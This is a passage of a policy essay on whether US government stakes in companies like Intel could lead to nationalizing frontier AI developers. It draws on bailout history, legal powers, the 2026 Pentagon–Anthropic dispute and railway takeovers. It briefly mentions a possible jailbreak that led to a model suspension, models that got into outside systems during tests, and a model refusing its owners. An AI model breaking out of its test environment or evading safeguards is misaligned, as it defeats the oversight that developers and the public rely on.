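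The car-finance company GMAC comes closest to following the route from a minority stake to government control. It first received government money in December 2008. When regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies in 2009, GMAC was the only one that needed more capital from the Treasury, which it received that December. Rock's written lecture gives the Treasury's stake as 56 percent, and the government still owned 37 percent in early 2014. Even so, GAO found that the Treasury, as an investor, had little or no involvement in the activities of GMAC or the two banks. The Treasury was much more involved at GM, Chrysler and AIG, where it was also a lender.

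The Obama administration chose to stay out of GM's daily business. In 2009 it announced that it would be a "reluctant shareholder" that would sell as soon as practical, vote only on core matters such as the choice of directors, and put no government employees on company boards. Under these rules, if GM had trained AI models, officials would have left the training runs to its managers.

But the rules were only a policy. Kahan and Rock (2011), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, concluded that neither legal structures such as trusts nor later review by judges would do much to stop a government with a controlling stake from interfering for political reasons. *The Government as Shareholder and Political Risk* argues that the government had great informal influence over the companies it rescued and did not hesitate to use it. The current administration is a less reluctant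 shareholder than the government was in 2009, and it has already put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board of U.S. Steel. A rescue on its terms might bring much more control than the 2009 rescues did. That control wouldn't have to last long either, since the four years that the government held its stake in AIG would cover several generations of AI models.

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both developers might fail as businesses. They reason that a frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. They also argue that leading models behave much alike, which pushes prices down, and that open and Chinese competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. If investors conclude that the companies will never earn a return,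 Schneier and Sanders want the federal government to take them over and separate model development from the data centres. Model development would move to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the data centres would become public utilities with local or regional owners. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

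The developers' finances give this argument some support. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029, and reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. But Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with revenue running at about $47 billion a year in May. A crash in share prices could still cut off funding for a company with growing sales, because it needs the money for training runs in advance.

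It's less clear that a crash would end in public ownership. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that someone would buy the pieces, and that seems likely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own much of the world's compute and would have strong reasons to bid for the models and the staff, whereas GM had no such buyers in 2009. The plan would also have trouble keeping researchers on civil-service pay while any private lab was still hiring. And Schneier and Sanders don't want a national AGI project. They call AGI a fanciful goal, and a government that followed their advice would own two leading developers and stop trying to build AGI at both.

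An earlier stake could make a rescue more likely. Officials would have an investment to protect and would already know the company. Lenders might assume that the state would back it and lend too freely, a danger that GAO calls moral hazard. These effects are plausible, but in 2008 the government moved within days to save companies in which it owned nothing. The damage a collapse would do probably mattered far more than who owned the shares.

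### Precedent and staff

When the Bush administration decided to lend to GM, no law clearly allowed it. Congress had considered a bill to help the carmakers but had not passed it. The administration instead used the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress had created about two months earlier, in October 2008, to buy troubled assets from "financial firms", a term whose definition did not mention manufacturers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration then built on this precedent.

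The government could acquire a stake in an AI developer in a similar way. The Commerce Department has already gone from investing in a large chipmaker to investing in quantum computing and a company that builds scientific AI models. Each time it had a recent contract to start from, and its lawyers know what they can ask for. In 2009 the government had to learn this during a crisis, and it hired outside asset managers for some holdings while a Treasury team oversaw GM and Chrysler. A president who wanted shares in OpenAI today would have staff who had already done dozens of deals.

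The people who handle the government's stakes know how to price them, negotiate their terms and eventually sell them. To run an AGI project, the government would also need people who can judge a training run, protect the weights from spies and decide when a model is safe to use. The deals so far have given the Commerce Department little practice in these tasks. If officials copied the Intel terms into an agreement with an AI developer, the government would get shares and possibly a profit, but it would still have to vote with the board.

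A change in the law could matter more than an accumulation of contracts. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, reports that some Republicans in Congress have moved to write equity stakes into statute. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren tried to amend the CHIPS Act so that companies receiving subsidies would have to give the government warrants, shares or senior debt. The amendment failed, but in 2025 the Trump administration obtained shares from Intel without any such provision. In February of that year it had ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a sovereign wealth fund. A law creating the fund could provide a budget, a permanent staff and clear authority to buy into AI developers. It could equally forbid the fund to vote its shares, which would make a takeover by shareholding harder than it is now.

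Government control through a stake can also be temporary. Kahan and Rock saw a choice between developing new structures of accountability and bringing what they called an "anomalous era of government control" to a speedy end. Government control of GM and AIG did end. When the Treasury sold its last GM shares, the limits on executive pay, the reporting rules and a ban on corporate jets all lapsed. The 2008–09 deals are a precedent for selling government stakes as well as buying them, though the current administration has shown more interest in buying.

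### Politics

The Cato Institute worries mainly about what the next government will do. In June 2026 its analyst DeHaven warned that Trump had opened a "Pandora's box". DeHaven argued that Republicans who kept quiet when the president took shares in Intel would have no principle left to cite against Senator Sanders, and that the two parties would argue only about who should use the power and for what.

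Senator Sanders's bill would collect half of the largest AI companies' stock as a one-time tax. He wants the government to use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considers harmful and push for ones it considers beneficial. DeHaven objects that the government already regulates, taxes and buys from these companies, and that it can't be a neutral regulator while owning stock in some of the competitors.

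Many on the left support public shareholding but distrust Trump's use of it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, criticize the Intel deal because almost no public debate preceded it, but they defend public shareholding itself, noting that public bodies own all or part of companies such as Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel. They see the main question as whether citizens will have any say in how a handful of companies use AI to remake work and public life. Not everyone on the left agrees. Wilkins and Tucker report that the economist Robert Reich has compared Trump's stakes to Nazism.

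The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to go much further and seize the AI developers without paying for them. He would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls on the American left to get used to the idea of taking industries from their owners. Ackerman specified that the government should pay nothing because many readers had mistaken his first article for a call for a bailout.

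There is decent evidence that opinion has moved. Sanders's amendment failed in 2022, and four years later a Republican president spoke warmly of the idea behind Sanders's bill. That same morning, David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, had warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized."

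It's hard to show that the government's stakes increased support for public ownership. Karp blamed executives who boast that AI lets them fire people. Lichtenberg describes anger among Trump's own supporters over jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists, and reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20 percent from its 2024 peak. This anger would exist even if the government had never bought a share in Intel. The Sanders and Warren amendment and the Biden administration's work on a sovereign wealth fund in late 2024 also came before Trump's purchases. The Intel deal probably weakened Republicans' objection in principle to public ownership without creating the demand for it. I expect that objection to matter most in a close vote in Congress.

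People who want the public to own AI developers disagree about what to do with them. Sanders wants to stop harmful decisions, Schneier and his co-author would drop AGI as a goal, and Ackerman thinks the developers hold a weapon of mass destruction. A government that these people put in charge might slow or stop training. But its successors would inherit its shares and board seats, and a later president could use them to race China to AGI.

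### Who decides where the chips go?

The government could also try to use its shares in a chipmaker to control what AI developers need. Suppose officials wanted their Intel stake to bring 100,000 advanced AI chips to a national project. They would run into a series of decisions that other people make:

1. Intel's managers decide which factories to build and what to make in them.
2. The company that designs an AI chip decides who manufactures it. Nvidia designs the largest share and uses TSMC, in which the US government owns nothing.
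3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron decide who gets the fast memory that an AI chip needs.
4. Nvidia decides which customers get its finished chips first.
5. The cloud companies that buy most of the chips decide how many to use themselves and how many to rent out.
6. The AI developer decides whether its machines train a new model or answer customers' questions.

The Intel shares give the government a little influence over the first of these decisions and none over the others. If Intel's board refused to make chips for the government's project, the government could not outvote it. If the board agreed, Intel would still need memory and a suitable chip design from someone else. AI developers can also buy chips from other companies, whereas the operators of early reactors needed enriched uranium that the government owned.

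On 18 November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, the company's newest manufacturing process. Until now Intel has mostly made chips for its own products, and *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) describes the deal as a milestone the company had been pursuing for years. The customer will use an improved version called 18A-P, which entered risk production (small batches made to prove that a process works) in June. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain how the new deal differs.

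박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, notes that it's too early to judge what the deal will bring in, because the customer's name, the size of the order and the date of mass production are all secret. Ben Bajarin, an industry analyst, guessed that the customer was Nvidia, Apple or one of the large cloud companies. He reasoned that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can't get enough CPU capacity from TSMC (凤凰网, *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！陈立武：18A芯片工艺签下首家外部客户*, 2026). AI developers need CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside AI chips in a data centre, but specialized chips like Nvidia's do most of the arithmetic in training.

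A separate deal may matter more for AI. Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use Intel's advanced packaging, which joins several small chips into one unit, for chips of its own design. If these include Microsoft's AI chips, Intel will have a role in the AI supply chain that it did not have when the government bought its shares, though Microsoft would still decide how to use the chips.

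The largest change would come with 14A, the process after 18A. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) lists the companies that were reportedly evaluating it in September. Evaluating the process doesn't commit them to using it, and Intel would need factories to serve them. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled plants in three countries and then ran out of capacity. A shortage makes control over who gets Intel's output more valuable, but Intel has strong reasons to use that output for its own processors.

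The stake could give the government real power over AI if Nvidia or Google moved its main AI chips to Intel and a war or blockade then cut off TSMC. Intel's managers would have to choose among customers desperate for chips, and a government that owned a tenth of the company would surely have a preference. But it would not need its shares to enforce that preference. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president reserve so much compute for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether this would work in practice is disputed, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts. But the Act would apply to Nvidia and the cloud companies as well as to Intel, whether or not the government owned shares in them.

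## Could a stake, or powers the government already has, make a takeover unnecessary?

Governments usually take over a company to get something they can't get by easier means. If a minority stake or an existing law already gives officials what they want, they have less reason to go further. On this view, the share purchases since 2025 make a nationalized AGI project less likely, or make no difference.

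### Would shares satisfy the people asking for more?

Part of the pressure for public ownership is a demand for money. President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that if the public shares in AI's success, "they're going to like it better" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Officials and AI executives had discussed using the government's shares to pay every household a dividend. That would satisfy voters who only want part of the profits, without the government having to run an AI developer.

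The sums may be too small to have that effect. Five percent of OpenAI, the share Sam Altman has suggested, was worth about $43 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, or roughly $125 for each American. OpenAI also loses money, so it has no profits to pay out. If AI developers become as profitable as their investors hope, the payments could grow large enough to weaken support for a takeover. But they would not satisfy officials who want control over what a model does. A dividend would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about how the military could use Anthropic's models.

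Owning shares might also make the government more careful with a developer, because it would share in the losses. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues in *AI*, its critique of the share plans, that a government shareholder has reason to raise returns and might favour companies it holds shares in when it awards contracts.

This incentive is weak when the stake is small. A government with 5 percent of a developer loses 5 cents of every dollar of value it destroys. If it owns 5 percent of every leading developer, it loses little when customers leave one for another. Pentagon officials could also seek a takeover without bearing the loss, since a drop in the value of the Commerce Department's shares doesn't come out of the Pentagon's budget. The steep fall in Intel's share price after June 2026 did not stop the administration from buying into other companies.

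Government stakes across the whole industry could make a national project more likely. The American Action Forum worries that government directors at competing developers would manage the industry as a whole instead of helping each company compete. US antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, for much the same reason. Government directors on every board could press the developers to share research or pool their chips, which would be closer to starting a national project than to making one unnecessary.

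Opponents of public ownership might respond to the purchases by passing limits on government stakes. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and a "soft" kind that includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. The American Action Forum thinks a transfer of OpenAI shares would require Congress to create a fund and name an agency to hold them. Congress could use that bill to ban the fund from voting its shares, but the administration took its stake in Intel without waiting for a new law, and not everyone in Congress wants limits. The Cairo Review notes that a recent draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. A voting ban would also leave the president's other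 powers over developers unchanged.

### Would the researchers stay?

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier developer for a few years, argues that a takeover might destroy what the government wanted. A lab's position depends on a few researchers whose most useful knowledge isn't written down. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so these researchers can move to a competitor at will. Many are already rich, and many chose their employer for its mission.

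jhallard imagines how coercion might go wrong, step by step:

1. The government forces a developer to retrain its model so that it stops refusing certain military requests. It gets the model, but the staff take twice as long as usual.
2. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the company has to reorganize the teams they led.
3. Investors start to price in political risk. The company struggles to raise money, although it has already promised to buy huge amounts of compute.
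4. The government guarantees those commitments and receives board seats in return. Security clearances and extra reporting slow the work further.
5. Customers move to better models elsewhere, and the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a thought experiment, and the evidence for it is thin. jhallard cites Meta, which hired researchers from its competitors at enormous salaries and, at the time of writing, had not caught up with them. That suggests money alone isn't enough to assemble a leading team, but researchers may respond differently to a government. Some would probably see a national project as a duty, especially in a war. Those who wanted to leave would have fewer places to go if the government took over every American developer at once.

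A government stake also has little effect on the risk of resignations. A passive owner of 5 percent doesn't change anyone's work, so researchers have no reason to quit when the government buys in. If officials later tried to take control, the risk would be about the same whether or not the government already owned stock. The risk of resignations is therefore a reason to expect fewer takeovers in general, but not a reason to think a stake makes them much more or less likely.

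Automated research could weaken the staff's position. Every frontier developer is trying to automate as much of its research as it can, and The Cairo Review mentions an essay Anthropic published in June 2026 on how close models were to improving themselves without human help. jhallard argues that a company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one in which 15 executives oversee automated research is much more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to handle. Washington could wait until the researchers mattered less, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

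This objection is serious because of the timing. A developer with an AIR-10 system, the milestone in the IAPS forecasts, would presumably need far fewer people for ordinary research, so the threat to resign would weaken just as the government's interest in control rose. The developer would still need people to judge whether the automated results are correct and safe to use, and jhallard concedes that the last 50 people in the building might keep great leverage. A model might also refuse to help its new owners if it had been trained to, though removing refusals by further training is much easier than building the model.

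### Powers that need no shares

The US government can already put heavy pressure on an AI developer without owning a stake in it. The table compares the government's main powers against the two conditions of the IAPS test.

| Power | What the government can do | Control over training | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put its orders first, direct scarce supplies, demand information | Indirect, by diverting compute | Perhaps to an existing model; lawyers dispute whether it could order a new one |
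| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get access | Little, unless foreign staff are essential | None |
| Procurement | Set contract terms or exclude a supplier | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees |
| Security rules | Decide who works on classified projects and where they store the results | Only over classified work | Only under a contract |
| Emergency law | Block foreign transactions; in narrow cases, occupy a plant that refuses military orders | Possible but untested | Possible but untested |

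Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters.

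It's much less clear that the Act could make a developer train a model it doesn't want to train. A government can specify a ventilator or a mask, but nobody can specify exactly how a retrained model will behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics (2024)* describes role-playing games in which partnerships between governments and AI companies very rarely involved the Act. Less than two years later, a real defence secretary threatened to use it.

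The standing order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce, so a private developer's research is usually outside it until the developer signs a contract for secret work. After that, officials can decide who sees the results and what kind of building the work happens in.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions that involve foreign interests. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 goes further. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces and take possession of a plant if its owner refuses to supply them, with fair compensation. Congress wrote section 18 with factories and mines in mind, and it's uncertain whether the "articles or materials" it covers would include the weights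 of an AI model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government tested several of these powers in 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's dispute with Anthropic began with a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, which the Pentagon awarded in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

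On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. A little over an hour before the deadline on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon had never before designated an American company a supply-chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

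Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, and they disagreed.

- **26 March:** A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation.
- **8 April:** The federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.
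- **27 August:** Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down the designation before her and blocked the government-wide ban.
- **25 September:** The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
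- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued in November that it probably would.

The government hurt Anthropic but did not get the contract it wanted. Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's version of Claude and couldn't see how the military used it. The Pentagon already had a capable model but lacked the right to use it freely.

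Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. This may explain why he never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, since a government that can switch suppliers has little reason to seize one. That would change if one developer pulled well ahead of the rest. Even in 2026, the government found Anthropic hard to give up. By August it was discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos, while defending the designation in court.

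A stake on the Intel terms would have made no difference to this dispute. The Pentagon wanted to change a usage policy, and shareholders don't vote on those.

### From Fable 5 to the White House accord

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to a new model before release. The process includes classified tests and protects company secrets. Trump had rejected a licence requirement, so developers could still release a model without permission. The Cairo Review describes the arrangement as "state access without formal state control".

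Within two weeks the government had blocked a model anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised concerns about a possible jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a developer may not know its users' nationalities. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

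Commerce withdrew the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News (2026), and Anthropic restored access. The government owned no share in Anthropic, yet for those 18 days it decided whether the public could use a leading AI model. But it did not take a copy of the model or tell Anthropic to stop training the next one, so the episode meets neither condition for a government-led project.

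AI executives had seen what Commerce could do to a model it was worried about, which gave them a reason to cooperate and may have made their cooperation less voluntary. They reportedly came to believe that the government expected early access to advanced models and regular consultation about launches. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in August that the White House was keeping its framework for reviewing models private. Representative Lori Trahan objected that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

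The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after several developers had disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of protection:

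- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December, his AI task force met the companies to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committees will "aim" to meet by 31 January as well.

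Under the accord, the auditors send their reports to the company's own directors, and the government gains no say over training. The accord could still make a takeover less likely by giving the administration an answer when people ask what it's doing about dangerous models. Its effect may depend on what the auditors find. If they report serious problems and a company carries on regardless, Congress will have a written record to cite in favour of much stronger control.

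### What stands in the way of seizure?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither granted it. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in labour disputes and decided against it. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress had opposed it.

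This precedent would count against a president who seized OpenAI by decree, but it might not apply to one acting under a statute. Congress had authorized the wartime takeover of the railways in advance, and it could do the same for AI developers in a crisis. The courts may also act too slowly. The government held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled, and Lin's final ruling on the Anthropic designation came six months after Trump's order. If an agency had copied a model's weights by the time a court ruled, returning the originals would achieve much less than returning a steel mill to its owners.

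The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally fair market value, when it takes private property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably owe money even if it took only a model's weights. It usually owes nothing for a regulation that merely makes a company less valuable, unless the regulation goes so far that a court treats it as a taking. Officials therefore have a strong financial reason to control a company through regulation instead of taking ownership.

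The government would also need money to buy an AI developer, and under the Constitution only Congress can appropriate it. Congress has provided nothing like the CHIPS Act grants for this purpose. A standing appropriation that pays court judgments against the government offers a partial way around this. A president with legal authority to take a company could take it first and let a court decide the compensation, though that would be an extraordinary amount to spend without a vote in Congress.

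A funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion. By late September, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

| What the government buys | At $852 billion | At $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 51 percent, from existing shareholders | $435 billion | $714 billion |
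| 100 percent, from existing shareholders | $852 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 51 percent, as newly issued shares | $887 billion | $1.46 trillion |

The last row is the most expensive way to buy a majority because the new money adds to the company's value. If OpenAI is worth V and the government pays x for new shares, the government owns x / (V + x) of the company. A 51% stake therefore requires x = 0.51V / 0.49, or about 1.04 times the company's original value. OpenAI would keep the cash and could spend it on training, whereas it would receive nothing if the government bought shares from existing shareholders.

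Even the cheapest of these purchases would cost about 16 times as much as all the government's deals through July 2026 combined. At the newer valuation, a 51 percent stake would cost more than the $700 billion that Congress authorized for the bank rescue fund in 2008. Buyers also tend to pay extra for control. If the government paid 30 percent above the March valuation, a 51 percent stake would cost $565 billion.

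Money alone might not give the government control of OpenAI. The government would also need the consent of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which has the right to appoint directors, or a law that overrode that right. Even then, it would depend on the owners of the data centres that OpenAI rents.

Owning 5 percent beforehand would save the government about $43 billion at the March valuation, but it would still have to pay for the other 95 percent, so an earlier stake does little to remove this barrier. A crash in the company's value would do far more, as would hiring the developer under contract instead of buying it.

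### Is nationalization a last resort?

Cheng and Katzke expected the government to reason roughly this way when they predicted soft nationalization. They thought a combination of levers would meet its national security concerns in nearly all scenarios, and they pointed to the size of the companies, the American preference for private competition, and the fact that developers such as Google's are part of larger businesses. They expected government involvement to grow over two to five years. *The End of the Foundation Model Era (2026)* similarly concludes that governments will assert control over strategic uses of AI without owning the technology behind it.

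The events of 2026 fit this thesis well. The government used procurement, a supply-chain designation, export controls and voluntary agreements, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but it did not buy or seize a developer. The thesis also explains why the government could drop the Fable 5 restriction so quickly, since a licence requirement is much easier to reverse than a nationalization.

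But government control did not build up steadily. Commerce reversed itself on Fable 5, a judge struck down one of the two designations, and the year's largest agreement left the companies to police themselves. The Cairo Review predicts that control will move from visibility to conditional permission, then to closer integration with defence work, and that nationalization will become a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis intervenes. A government halfway along that path would have done much the same things by the end of 2026, so these events would also be unsurprising in the early stages of a full takeover.

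One reader of Cheng and Katzke's essay thought they had treated AI as a normal technology. The reader argued that if the government became truly alarmed about superintelligence, it would find a way past the legal and economic obstacles, and the result would be nationalization or something that looked just like it. Cheng and Katzke replied that this might eventually happen, but that officials would need several years to become that worried and would try other measures in the meantime.

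Much therefore depends on whether those years are available. In 2026 the government threatened one developer and, less than four months later, blocked its newest models. The Cairo Review lists four events that could speed up government action: a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. Any of these could happen before Congress settles what powers the president has, and officials would then use whatever means they already had.

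A government can use export controls to keep a model from foreigners and procurement rules to punish a supplier. But neither power lets it force an unwilling company to build a particular system, or easily merge three rival developers into one project. To do either, it would have to persuade the companies, pay them or take them over.

If persuasion or payment worked, the government wouldn't need to nationalize a company, but it could still lead an AGI project. Barnett and Scher list both nationalization and a public-private partnership as ways to build one. They suggest that a project might begin with the modest aim of keeping the American lead and only later seek strategic dominance. Cheap and flexible powers can therefore make the government less likely to buy or seize OpenAI but more likely to direct the company's most important training run.

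## What happened when states took over railways?

In December 1917, the US government took control of most of the country's railways without buying them, and it returned them 26 months later. Prussia began buying up its private lines in 1879 and kept them. France merged its railways into a company majority-owned by the state in 1937. The United States formed Conrail out of bankrupt lines in 1976 and sold it eleven years later. The amount of state ownership before these takeovers varied widely.

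| Takeover | What the state already owned | Trigger | Legal instrument | What the owners got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, from 1879 | 28 percent of the network | Bismarck's plans and a new minister | A series of purchase laws | Cash, state bonds or fixed yearly interest | Nearly all lines in state hands by 1909 |
| United States, 1917 | None of the companies | Wartime congestion | A 1916 army funding act, then the Federal Control Act of 1918 | Yearly rent based on past income | Returned in March 1920 |
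| France, 1937 | Two regional networks | The companies' debts | An agreement that the government approved by decree-law | 49 percent of the new company | Full state ownership under a 1982 law |
| United States, 1976 | None of the companies | Bankruptcy | Acts of 1973 and 1976 | Payment for most of the assets | Sold to the public in 1987 |

### Prussia buys out its competitors

Prussia's first railways were private. The Spectator, a London weekly that followed the state takeover in 1879, reported that an 1838 law let the government buy any line thirty years after it opened. The price was 25 times the average yearly dividend over the previous five years, so a share that had paid 4 marks a year would cost 100 marks.

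Around 1850 the Prussian state began to build and buy railways, often because no private investor would. It also ran some private lines for their shareholders. It gained more railways when it annexed neighbouring territories in 1866, and the indemnity from the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 helped pay for further expansion. By April 1879, the state owned 5,255 km of line and managed another 3,852 km for private owners, while private companies ran 9,430 km themselves, according to *ドイツにおける鉄道国有化* (Yamada, 1987), a history of the Prussian takeover.

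Chancellor Otto von Bismarck first wanted the new German Empire to own the railways. Other German states resisted, and in 1876 he began preparing for Prussia to act alone. Yamada identifies a change of trade minister in March 1878 as the immediate trigger. The outgoing minister had preferred a mix of state and private lines, but his successor, Maybach, wanted state railways. In autumn 1879 the cabinet asked parliament for the power to buy four companies that together had about 3,360 km of line. The lower house agreed by 256 votes to 155.

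The Prussian government kept its bids secret until it judged share prices suitable, so that speculators couldn't drive them up. If a line paid good dividends, the state took over its management at once and gave shareholders a fixed yearly payment instead. It could then wait several years before buying the company and dissolving it. It bought out the shareholders of weaker lines quickly, with cash or government bonds. By the end of 1884, the state owned most of the network, according to *Ten years of daily stock prices on seven major Prussian railways (1875–1884)* (Buchner and Jopp, 2020). In 1909 it owned 37,400 km, while private companies owned 2,900 km. The railways brought in 21 percent of the state's revenue in 1879 and 48 percent in 1900.

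Railroad Gazette's *The Argument for State Railroad Ownership*, a translation from 1880, sets out the cabinet's case for the purchases, much of which is about waste. In 1877 Prussia had 50 separate railway managements and 175 stations where lines under different managements met, and freight wagons ran empty for more than a third of the distance they covered. Three complete lines connected Berlin with the industrial west, although any one of them could have carried the ordinary traffic. Ministers also cited national defence. They had considered stricter regulation and concluded that it wouldn't work, because the state could not supervise the companies closely enough without violating their legal rights.

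The Spectator doubted the economic case. It pointed out that the existing state lines needed twice as many workers as private ones to do the same work, and that private lines carried goods more cheaply. It thought Bismarck's real aim was to bind the Empire together under Berlin's authority. The later purchases fit this reading fairly well. A second law, in 1882, concentrated on lines connecting Prussia with other German states, and one of the railways Prussia bought soon afterwards served the naval port of Kiel.

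I think the railways that Prussia already owned helped cause the takeover, because they gave the government power over the companies it wanted to buy. The Spectator wrote that any company that held out for a better price "could be crushed", since the state controlled so much of the surrounding system. Ministers hinted at the same thing when they told parliament that the government had so far spared private lines the full force of its own network and couldn't do so for much longer. The government also had trained officials who could run whatever it bought, and each new line was worth more to the state because it connected to lines the state already had.

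Owning some railways doesn't explain why Bismarck wanted the rest, though, since Prussia had owned lines for almost thirty years without trying to buy out the industry. Yamada describes the takeovers of 1876–78 as rescues of struggling companies and says they were unconnected to the later plan, although he notes that some historians call them a prelude to it. State ownership probably made the purchase cheaper and quicker once Bismarck and Maybach had decided on it.

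Prussia's holdings were also of a different kind from the ones Washington has now. Prussia owned whole railways that competed with private companies, and it could threaten those companies by cutting rates or sending traffic elsewhere. The equivalent in AI would be a government laboratory strong enough to take customers from OpenAI. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI doesn't let the government threaten the company in this way.

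### The United States rents an industry

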